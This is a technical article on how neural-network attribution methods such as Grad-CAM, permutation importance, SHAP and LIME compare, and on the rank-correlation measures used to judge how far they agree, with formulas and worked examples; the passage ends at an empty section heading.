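# Do attribution methods agree? Grad-CAM, permutation importance and rank correlation across neural architectures

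## What attribution methods compute

Attribution methods score the parts of an input by how much they matter to a trained model's output. The parts may be pixels or regions of an image, words of a text or columns of a table. People use these methods because many models, especially neural networks, make decisions using millions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret as reasons. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they measure different things.

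Two attribution methods can give very different results for the same classifier. *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas et al., 2024) trained 15 image classifiers to tell photographs of a home or hotel from other scenes. For each classifier, it selected training data in which the presence of a different object, such as a television or a person, matched the label exactly. It then ranked all 15 objects by their importance to each classifier. Permutation importance, which shuffles an object across the images and records how far performance falls, identified the planted object. Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap for each image, did not, at least when each object was scored by its overlap with the heatmap. Each classifier ended in a weighted sum over detected objects, so the true weights were known. Across the 15 classifiers, the permutation scores correlated with those weights at 0.73 and the Grad-CAM scores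 at -0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Between-method agreement is how similar the rankings are when two attribution methods are applied to the same model, and between-model agreement is how similar they are when one method is applied to different models. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied between-model agreement in six image networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They wanted to know whether the heatmaps could reveal anything about human judgement. The claim that they can is hard to maintain if equally good predictors produce different heatmaps. Either comparison requires knowing what is being ranked and then measuring how alike the two orderings are, usually with a rank correlation.

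### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) was designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each place. Filters in late layers respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, but their feature maps still keep the layout of the image. The fully connected layers that often follow lose that layout. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) therefore takes its explanation from the last convolutional layer.

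The user first picks a class $c$, say "tiger cat", and runs the image through the network to get the score $y^c$ for that class, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, that is, how fast the score would rise if that cell's activation rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the cells of a feature map, numbered $p = 1$ to $Z$, gives that map (or channel) a single weight:

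$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

The method next adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero. This last operation is the rectifier, or ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG-16 network the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the image.

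In a toy example with two feature maps of four cells each, the first map has activations of 3 and 0 in the top row, 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 2 in the top row, 2 and 0 in the bottom row, and a weight of -1. Their weighted sum is 1.5 and -2 in the top row, and -1.5 and 0 in the bottom row. The rectifier sets the negative values to zero, so only the top left cell stays positive and the other three tie at zero. The bottom left cell contained some evidence for the class but more against it, and the final map no longer distinguishes it from the bottom right cell, which had no activation in either feature map.

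Each of these steps is a choice that affects the ranking. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, removing the rectifier raised the error rate from about 60% to 75%. Re Depaolini and Hasson, whose networks output a rating rather than a class, kept the negative values because a region that lowers the rating is also informative. The averaging step gives each feature map a single weight, so a region can score highly even where the later layers don't use that map. Re Depaolini and Hasson add that enlarging a coarse grid can make the heatmap too smooth, and that some channels get large weights only because they are useful for nearly any image.

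Grad-CAM's results also depend on the layer where it is applied. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it located objects progressively worse as they moved to shallower layers. In a 200-layer network, the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the grid shrank. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that researchers apply different methods at different layers, which skews any comparison between them. Some apparent disagreement between methods may therefore come from the difference in layers.

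### Permutation importance

Permutation importance comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are collections of decision trees. It works on any model, because it needs only the model's predictions, a dataset with correct labels and a measure of error. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page of the Python machine-learning library, starts by running the model on the data and recording its baseline performance. It then shuffles the values of one feature across the dataset, so that each example receives that feature's value from some other example while everything else stays in place. The same model, without retraining, predicts again. The drop in performance is the importance of the feature. Since one shuffle may be lucky or unlucky, the procedure repeats the step and averages before moving to the next feature. Written with a loss,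 where higher means worse, the importance of feature $j$ over $K$ shuffles is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{j,k} - L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the baseline loss and $L_{j,k}$ the loss after the $k$-th shuffle. With accuracy in place of loss, the subtraction runs the other way round.

Shuffling a feature keeps its distribution of values and destroys only its connection with the label and the other features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, formalize this as "model reliance", the expected loss with the feature switched between examples, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means no reliance. They average over every possible pairing of examples, whereas Breiman used one random shuffle. They also allow a difference in place of the ratio, which ranks the features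 of a single model in the same order because the baseline loss is the same for every feature.

The number of shuffles can matter more. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes, and its two most important features are a blood measurement (0.204) and body mass index (0.176). The standard deviation over 30 shuffles is about 0.05 for each, which is larger than the difference between the two scores, so a single shuffle could easily reverse their order. The choice of performance measure can matter too. Sex is clearly important under two of the three measures that scikit-learn tries, but not under the third, mean absolute percentage error.

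Correlated features cause the best-known problem with permutation importance. If two columns carry much the same information and the model uses both, shuffling one leaves the other in place, so performance barely falls and both look unimportant. Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with images of handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a feature. A network retrained on the top 10% of pixels by permutation importance classified 89.3% of digits correctly, while one retrained on the bottom 10% classified 86.7% correctly. Varma attributes this to correlation between pixels, which spreads the useful ones across both groups. However, retraining tests how much information the pixels contain, not which pixels the original network used. Jabbour and colleagues defend permutation importance on similar grounds, arguing that if a model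 relies on only one of two correlated features, the method correctly identifies which.

Photographs pose a more basic problem, because an object such as a chair has no column of its own to shuffle. Swapping the pixels of chairs between pictures would produce nonsense. Jabbour and colleagues instead shuffled the word "chair" between captions and used an image generator to make new pictures from the altered captions. Their scores therefore depend on the generator as well as the classifier, and they checked that the generator changed the intended object and no others.

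### One prediction or a whole dataset

Grad-CAM is a local method that explains one prediction for one image, with respect to a chosen class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got quite different heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so Grad-CAM can explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Permutation importance is a global method that gives each feature one number for the whole dataset. It needs labels because it measures how much the feature contributes to correct predictions.

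Grad-CAM and permutation importance measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. On test pictures with the same bias, shuffling hairstyles should reduce accuracy. But if hairstyle had no relation to occupation or to anything else in the test pictures, shuffling it would only replace one random hairstyle with another. The expected loss would not change, so the permutation importance would be zero. Hairstyle would still affect individual predictions, and Grad-CAM could still highlight it.

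Researchers can turn local scores into global ones by averaging. *VG-TIE* (2026) encodes table rows as images so that a convolutional network can classify them. It multiplies each Grad-CAM heatmap by the brightness of the pixels that represent each feature, then averages the products over all samples. The resulting global ranking orders features by average support for a class, not by lost accuracy. A feature that decides a few cases but is irrelevant to the rest will rank low.

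*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes a method called Feature Permutation that produces an attribution map for each image. The method is therefore local, although its name resembles that of Breiman's permutation importance.

### The other methods

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides image attribution methods into those that compute gradients and those that alter the input and observe the output.

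The simplest gradient method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value, often without its sign. It shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value. The two methods can rank inputs in opposite orders even in a trivial model. If the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, then $x_1$ ranks first by gradient (3 against 1), but $x_2$ ranks first by gradient times input (5 against 3).

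Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values, so that the attributions add up to the change in output between the two images. SmoothGrad adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps, which suppresses the speckle typical of plain gradients.

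Occlusion covers a patch of the image, records how far the score falls, and moves the patch along. The results depend on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined three sizes, which took about two hours per image for 60 networks. Selvaraju and colleagues also used occlusion as a reference for evaluating Grad-CAM, and found an average rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 photographs. Although this correlation is weak, they took it as evidence of faithfulness because the older methods they tested scored lower.

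LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's version, an algorithm first divided the image into at most 150 regions of similar colour and texture. The researchers then made 1,200 copies, each with random regions painted over in the image's average colour, recorded the network's output for each copy, and fitted a linear model that predicts the output from the regions left visible. The model's coefficients are the attributions, and they mean little if the model fits badly.

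SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It scores each feature by how much the model's output changes when the feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The exact average usually takes too much computation, so methods such as Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP estimate it.

A network with attention layers computes attention weights whenever it runs. These weights are the proportions, adding up to one, in which each word or image patch takes in information from the others. Some researchers read them as attributions. A large network has many attention layers, so anyone who does this must choose which layers to use or how to combine them.

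Different families of attribution methods produce maps with different textures. *A deep learning-based computational pipeline predicts developmental outcome in retinal organoids* compares eight methods on images of one lab-grown piece of retinal tissue, for three convolutional networks. The methods related to Grad-CAM produced compact hotspots, those that alter the input produced separate patches, and the gradient methods produced broad, diffuse patterns. A coarse grid like Grad-CAM's almost inevitably shows blobs when enlarged to full size, so some of the disagreement between such maps comes from their resolution.

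### Kinds of network

Convolutional networks such as VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet combine neighbouring pixels first and wider areas only in later layers, and Grad-CAM can use their feature maps directly. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, and its attention layers let every patch draw on every other from the start. Applying Grad-CAM to it requires arranging the patch activations back into a grid, and by then each patch may contain information from anywhere in the image. In a convolutional layer that ends in a rectifier, activations are never negative, so the sign of a channel's weight determines whether the channel counts for or against the class. Transformer activations can be negative, and a negative weight times a negative activation counts as support. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) examined whether such differences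 between architectures change how attribution methods rank against each other on evaluation scores. The rankings changed little for most methods, except for the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

Recurrent networks read a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of measurements, one element at a time and carry a summary forward in a hidden state. Attributions go to words or time steps rather than image regions, and an early word can affect the output only through the hidden states that follow it. Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all work on recurrent networks, but attention weights are available only if the designer has added an attention layer. Permutation importance also works if each feature means the same thing in every example, which is true of a column of hourly temperatures but not of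 the fifth word in a sentence.

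## How rank correlation measures agreement

A Grad-CAM score is a weighted sum of activations, a permutation score is a loss of accuracy, and a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model, so subtracting one from another gives nothing meaningful. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 24 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. Most instead compared which features ranked highest (21 of 25), whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19) and the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also compared the order of particular pairs, for example whether salary outranked credit score.

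Ranks allow comparison between scores in different units, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the gap between the two leading features is well within the noise of shuffling, yet swapping them changes a rank correlation as much as swapping two neighbouring features whose scores differ tenfold.

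Comparing attribution values can miss changes in feature ranking, even between runs of a single method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and inputs. Each run drew a new sample of 100 background rows, which SHAP uses to fill in the features it treats as absent. On a credit dataset with ten features, almost none of the distances between the runs' values exceeded the researchers' reference level. For one neural network, however, the most important feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs.

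### Tau, rho and W

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is based on pairs of features. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its two features in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. $D$ is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other.

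Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it depends only on the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature $i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, one feature that moves a long way lowers it more than several features that move one place each. When agreement is weak, rho is typically about one and a half times Kendall's tau, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

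Suppose method A ranks six features from 1 to 6. Method B gives the same features the ranks 1, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3, so it keeps the top two and reverses the rest. The six pairs among the last four features are discordant and the other nine are concordant, so tau is (9 - 6)/15 = 0.20. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so rho is 0.43. Method C swaps the first and third features, giving the ranks 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6. Three pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.60, and rho is 0.77.

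Both coefficients therefore place method C much closer to method A than B is, although C ranks a different feature first. If these rankings were used to explain a refused loan, the applicant would get the same two leading reasons from A and B, but a different first reason from C. Tau is higher for A and C because it counts every pair equally, and the bottom four features form more pairs than the top three.

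For more than two rankings there is Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance. Add up the ranks that each feature receives from the $m$ rankings, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

W ranges from 0 to 1. For m rankings, it is related to the average rho over all pairs, $\bar\rho$, by $\bar\rho = (mW-1)/(m-1)$. Methods A, B and C together have a W of 0.57 and an average rho of 0.35, while three random rankings would have an average W of 0.33. A value of W therefore means little without the number of rankings. Anmella, Corponi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Digital Biomarkers of Illness Activity in Mood Episodes*, used permutation importance to rank seven channels of wristband data, such as heart rate and movement, in several classification tasks. They found a W of 0.383 across the tasks, which they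 called fair agreement. That value would correspond to an average rho of 0.23 with five rankings and 0.31 with nine.

### The six measures of Krishna and colleagues

Krishna and colleagues used their interviews to define six measures, which much of the later work on disagreement has adopted. The first four compare the top $k$ features of each explanation, and the last two apply to any set of features the user selects.

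| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ features that the two explanations share |
| Rank agreement | Fraction that they share and place at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Fraction that they share and give the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction that they share with the same rank and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over the selected features |
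| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs of selected features that both explanations put in the same order |

Feature agreement is the same as top-k overlap, while rank agreement is much stricter. Suppose two methods rank ten features in the same order, except that the second moves the fifth feature to first place and the four above it move down by one. For the top five, feature agreement is then 1 and rank agreement is 0, although only four of the 45 feature pairs are discordant and tau is 0.82.

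Pairwise rank agreement contains the same information as tau. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so with $N$ pairs in total $D = N - C$, and

$$\tau = \frac{C-(N-C)}{N} = 2\,\frac{C}{N} - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C}{N} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Methods B and C thus have pairwise agreements with A of 0.60 and 0.80. Random rankings average 0.50, so 0.60 is only a little above chance. Other papers measure disagreement instead. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for features that depend on each other, reports $(1-\tau_b)/2$, where $\tau_b$ is the version of tau corrected for ties. Without ties, this score is the fraction of discordant pairs.

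### Giving more weight to the top

Several papers reject plain rank correlation because users mostly care about the top of the list. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) raises this objection to tau and to Spearman's footrule, the sum of the absolute differences in rank. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which ranks training documents rather than input features, criticizes Spearman's rho because the bottom ranks dominate it.

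Tau can understate or overstate how well two rankings agree on their top items. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) ranks about four million Wikipedia pages by the number of links pointing to them and by PageRank, which also accounts for where the links come from. The top 20 pages were nearly the same, but tau was only 0.75 because the rankings disagreed more about pages with few links. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, tau was 0.31. Two other rankings had a tau of 0.92 but no pages in common in their top 20. Similarly, most pixels in a photograph are background, and two attribution maps can agree on the object but order the background differently, which lowers tau.

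Top-k overlap is the simplest remedy, but its result depends on $k$. In the six-feature example, method B matches A better than C does at $k = 2$ (1.00 against 0.50) and worse at $k = 3$ (0.67 against 1.00). Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top-k list. The Jaccard index is lower than the overlap unless both are 0 or both are 1. For example, if two lists share half their features, the overlap is 0.50 and the Jaccard index is one third.

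Chance overlap also grows with $k$, because two random rankings of $n$ features share an average fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$. When Krishna and colleagues compared explanations on a dataset with seven features, they set $k$ to 5, where random rankings overlap by 0.71 on average and the lowest possible overlap is 0.60. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) addresses a related problem in text by leaving out every word that no method puts in its top $k$, since agreement about irrelevant words would inflate the score.

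*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) keeps some of the order by applying the footrule to the top $k$ columns and giving all the others the same average rank. Its two methods for estimating the same Shapley values often agreed perfectly on the first few columns of a database but agreed less as $k$ grew, as one would expect if the lower ranks are mostly estimation error.

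Weighted tau avoids a sharp cut-off. Vigna gives each feature a weight of one divided by its rank, and gives each pair of features the sum of their weights. The coefficient is the weight of the concordant pairs minus the weight of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight. Because the weights differ between the two rankings, Vigna calculates the coefficient once with each and averages the results. On Wikipedia, the correlation between incoming links and PageRank was 0.75 with plain tau and 0.95 with weighted tau. But the result depends heavily on how quickly the weights fall. It was 0.76 with weights that fall logarithmically and 1.00 with weights that fall with the square of the rank.

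Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, averages the top-k overlaps at every depth and gives shallow depths more weight. With $A_d$ for the overlap at depth $d$, Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it as

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline. RBO can compare lists that contain different items, which tau can't do. For a fixed set of features, Hwang and colleagues use a finite version with $p = 1 - 1/n$. It is not a correlation, however, and its values look high. For six features, even a completely reversed ranking scores 0.51 in this version.

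| Agreement with method A | B (same top two, rest reversed) | C (first and third exchanged) | Average for random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted tau | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

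Top-weighted measures suit explanations that people will read as a short list of reasons, while plain tau suits questions about the whole ranking, such as which columns a hospital could stop collecting. Neely and colleagues, who compared attribution methods on text, object to using rank correlation to test explanations at all.

### Ties and signs

Because of Grad-CAM's rectifier, a large part of the map may be tied at zero. Tau-b, the version of tau that corrects for ties, is the default in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing:

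$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T)(C+D+U)}}$$

Here $T$ counts the pairs tied only in the first ranking and $U$ those tied only in the second. The formula excludes pairs tied in both.

Ignoring ties can change the sign of the correlation. Suppose two Grad-CAM maps of 7 × 7 cells each have nine positive cells, with none in common, and the remaining 31 cells are zero in both. Tau-b is -0.20, which is appropriately negative for maps that highlight different places. If the software breaks ties by position in the grid, the 31 shared zeros are ranked in the same order in both maps, which adds 465 concordant pairs. Plain tau is then about 0.33.

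Corsi and Urbano found this kind of inflation in RBO scores when they broke ties between search results by document number, and they point out that breaking ties at random adds noise instead. Fixed tie-breaking is still common. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* breaks ties alphabetically. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, rank pixels by sorting their positions twice, a standard trick that gives tied values different ranks. Krishna and colleagues' definition of pairwise rank agreement records only whether the first feature of a pair is more important than the second, so when one explanation has a tie, the result can depend on the order in which the features are listed.

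Tau-b is limited too, because it can't reach 1 if only one of the rankings has ties. For example, one of the maps above, with nine positive cells and 40 zeros, might be compared with a map that ranks the nine cells in the same order and gives the other 40 different, lower values. Tau-b would be 0.58, even though the maps don't rank any pair of cells in opposite orders. Keeping Grad-CAM's negative values, as Re Depaolini and Hasson did, removes most of these ties.

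When scores can be negative, features can be ranked by signed score or by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues use absolute value, so a feature that counts strongly against the prediction ranks as important. If one method gives three features the scores 3, 2 and 1 and another gives them -3, -2 and -1, the rankings by absolute value are identical and the signed rankings are exactly reversed. Ranking by absolute value therefore needs to be paired with a measure of sign agreement. It is also poorly suited to comparisons with a rectified Grad-CAM map, which gives strong evidence against the class the same score as no evidence, zero. Signed scores make more sense for permutation importance, because a negative score usually means that shuffling a useless feature happened to improve the model's performance.

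### Few features and many pixels

Tables often have so few columns that large correlations arise by chance. For two independent rankings without ties, the standard deviation of tau is

$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

With seven features, the standard deviation of tau under independence is 0.32. Rejecting independence at the 5% level in a two-sided test requires a tau of at least 0.71, which means at most three of the 21 pairs can be discordant. In the six-feature example, 7% of all possible rankings agree with method A at least as well as method C does, and 36% agree at least as well as method B. SciPy can calculate such exact p-values only when there are no ties, and otherwise uses a large-sample approximation.

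Averaging reduces the uncertainty for local attributions, because each prediction gives another pair of rankings to compare. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard deviation of the average correlation would fall to 0.01. But predictions from one model are not independent. If a method always ranks the same column highly, any chance agreement this produces will recur on every row. Permutation importance produces one ranking per model and dataset, so comparing it with one other global ranking gives a single correlation, whose uncertainty can't be reduced by averaging.

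For images, the number of pixels greatly overstates the number of independent values. In many convolutional networks the last layer is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, which software enlarges to 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels. If a researcher treats the pixels as independent, the standard deviation of tau is 0.003, and a correlation of 0.05 lies 17 standard deviations from zero. With the original 49 cells the standard deviation is 0.10, and the same correlation is half a standard deviation from zero. Enlarging the map added no information, so a significance test on pixels is meaningless. Even 49 is too high a count, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the photograph. It makes more sense to calculate one correlation per image and treat the images as the sample.

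### Smooth maps, central objects and averages

Smoothness affects the correlation itself as well as the test. The correlation between unrelated smooth maps still averages zero, but values far from zero are common because each map consists of only a few blobs, which may or may not coincide. If the maps share a broad pattern, smoothing also raises the correlation by removing the fine detail in which they differ.

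Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so any two methods that respond to objects will usually score the centre above the corners. If this shared pattern accounts for half the variance in every map, the expected linear correlation is 0.5 even between maps of two different photographs.

The order of averaging and correlating also affects the result. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each network. To measure consistency within an architecture, they correlated all 45 pairs of an image's ten maps and averaged the results. To compare architectures, they first averaged the ten maps from each and then correlated the two averages. Averaging maps cancels much of the variation between training runs, which raises the correlations. For example, if maps from the same architecture correlate at 0.5, single maps from two different architectures correlate at 0.3, and all maps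 have equal variance, the averages of ten will correlate at 0.55. The procedure therefore favoured agreement across architectures, but Re Depaolini and Hasson still found that agreement to be weak.

### Structural similarity and region overlap

Image researchers often use two measures that are not rank correlations. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares the values inside it, using their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$:

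$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. SSIM depends on the maps' values, so researchers first have to rescale both maps to the same range, and a single extreme pixel can alter the result. Two maps that highlight different small spots on a blank background can also score highly, because each factor is about 1 where both maps are flat and close to zero.

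Intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index applied to pixels, converts each map into a region, such as the top 25% of pixels, and divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The order of the pixels inside or outside the regions doesn't affect the score. Regions that don't overlap score zero, whether they are side by side or in opposite corners. At Re Depaolini and Hasson's thresholds of the top 5%, 15% and 25%, randomly scattered pixels would give an IoU of about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14.

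These measures can differ widely on the same maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar made small changes to photographs, such as rotating them or adding noise, and compared each method's maps before and after whenever the predicted class stayed the same. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the average SSIM was 0.71, the Spearman score 0.60 and the Jaccard index of the top 100 values 0.06. The Spearman score is $(\rho+1)/2$, so rho was only 0.21. For Grad-CAM, the SSIM was 0.89, the Spearman score 0.97 (a rho of 0.93) and the Jaccard index 0.31. They suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid absorbs small disturbances, which would keep the overall ranking stable while the exact peak moves. Using only the top 100 values probably exaggerates the contrast. They store three colour values for each pixel, and Grad-CAM has only one score per location, so its top 100 values presumably cover about 33 pixels,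 while one cell of its original grid covers 1,024.

### What to compare a score with

An agreement score needs at least a lower reference point, and the simplest is the score for random rankings. A study should report its average score and spread for random rankings with the same number of features, $k$ and pattern of ties. For attribution maps, this baseline is too easy to beat because randomly scattered pixels lack smoothness and a central pattern. A better baseline correlates the first method's map of one photograph with the second method's map of another. These mismatched pairs preserve the patterns that the methods produce for all images and remove only what is specific to the image.

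Hwang and colleagues use a more demanding reference. They randomly change one ranking many times, making small changes more likely than large ones, and measure how far apart the resulting rankings are. In up to 49% of comparisons between SHAP runs on the credit data, the top three features differed by more than this reference. The percentage depends on how strongly they change the rankings, and they describe the reference as a yardstick, not a significance test.

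An upper reference point, or ceiling, is just as useful, because two methods are unlikely to agree better than one method agrees with itself. Rerunning SHAP, LIME or permutation importance with a new random seed shows how well each agrees with itself. If mismatched photographs give a baseline correlation of 0.4, two methods on the same photograph correlate at 0.5, and repeated runs of either method correlate at 0.9, then the agreement between the methods is only a fifth of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. Grad-CAM gives the same map every time for the same network and image, so estimating its ceiling requires a change such as slightly altering the image or retraining the network.

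## What theory says about when methods should agree

Two attribution methods can rank features in opposite orders even for a model as simple as $f = 3a + b$. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are independent, with means of zero and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it ranks $a$ first. Permutation importance ranks $b$ first. If the labels equal the model's output plus independent noise, replacing $a$ with another random value $a'$ raises the expected squared error by

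$$E\big[(3a' - 3a)^2\big] = 2 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.18$$

In general, the rise is $2\beta^2\sigma^2$ for a feature with coefficient $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives 2 for $b$.

Both rankings are correct and nothing is wrong with the model, even though Kendall's tau between the rankings is -1. A one-unit change in $a$ moves the output three times as far as a one-unit change in $b$, but one unit is ten standard deviations of $a$, so such a change almost never happens. Nearly all the variation in the output comes from $b$.

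The gradient's ranking depends on the units of the inputs. Dividing each input by its standard deviation rewrites the model as $0.3a^* + b^*$. Its predictions are unchanged, but the gradient now ranks $b$ first as well. For a linear model with independent, standardized inputs, the two methods always agree, because one sorts features by $|\beta|$ and the other by $\beta^2$. Gradient times input can still rank the features differently, because it scores each prediction separately. If the inputs are normally distributed, $3a$ is larger in magnitude than $b$ for about 19% of predictions.

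### What each method measures

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mostly because they measure different effects, not because some work better than others. They sort the methods designed for neural networks into four groups that give different scores even in a linear model.

| Group | Examples | Score of a feature with coefficient β and value x |
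| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | β |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, basic layer-wise relevance propagation | βx |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | β(x − x′), where the user chooses the baseline x′ |
| Shapley-based | GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP | β(x − average x) |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and DeepSHAP averages its results over many baselines.

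The choice of baseline alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose $a$ in the linear model averages 1 instead of 0, and one input has $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0.5$. Gradient times input gives 3.3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. SHAP gives 0.3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, because it measures $a$ from its average rather than from zero.

Koenen and Wright tested the groups on artificial data in which they knew each feature's true effect. They generated outcomes by adding the effects of 12 features, trained networks on 200 such datasets, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test examples. For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad varied around zero. Shapley-based methods, and reference-based methods that used the average input as the baseline, correlated strongly with the true effects in every setting. Gradient times input did nearly as well when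 the effects were linear, but worse when they were nonlinear.

In another simulation, Koenen and Wright let only 10 of 20 features affect the outcome and checked whether those ten had the largest absolute attributions. The gradient did very well, separating useful from useless features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Reference-based methods had clear weaknesses, even with the average input as baseline. An important feature at its average value contributes nothing relative to that baseline, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking for that prediction. The gradient thus shows whether the network uses a feature, but not how much the feature contributed to a particular prediction.

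Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. Their evidence supports this for additive models, in which each feature has its own separate effect. In these models, changing the baseline only adds a constant to each feature's scores. This doesn't change the correlation across examples, but it can reorder the features within one example. When features interact, the baseline's effect on one feature's score can depend on the value of another feature. For example, for $f = x_1x_2$ and a baseline of $(b_1, b_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2)/2$. The simulations had no interactions or correlated features, and the networks had only fully connected layers, so it is still unclear how much of the disagreement on photographs comes from baselines.

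### Different neighbourhoods

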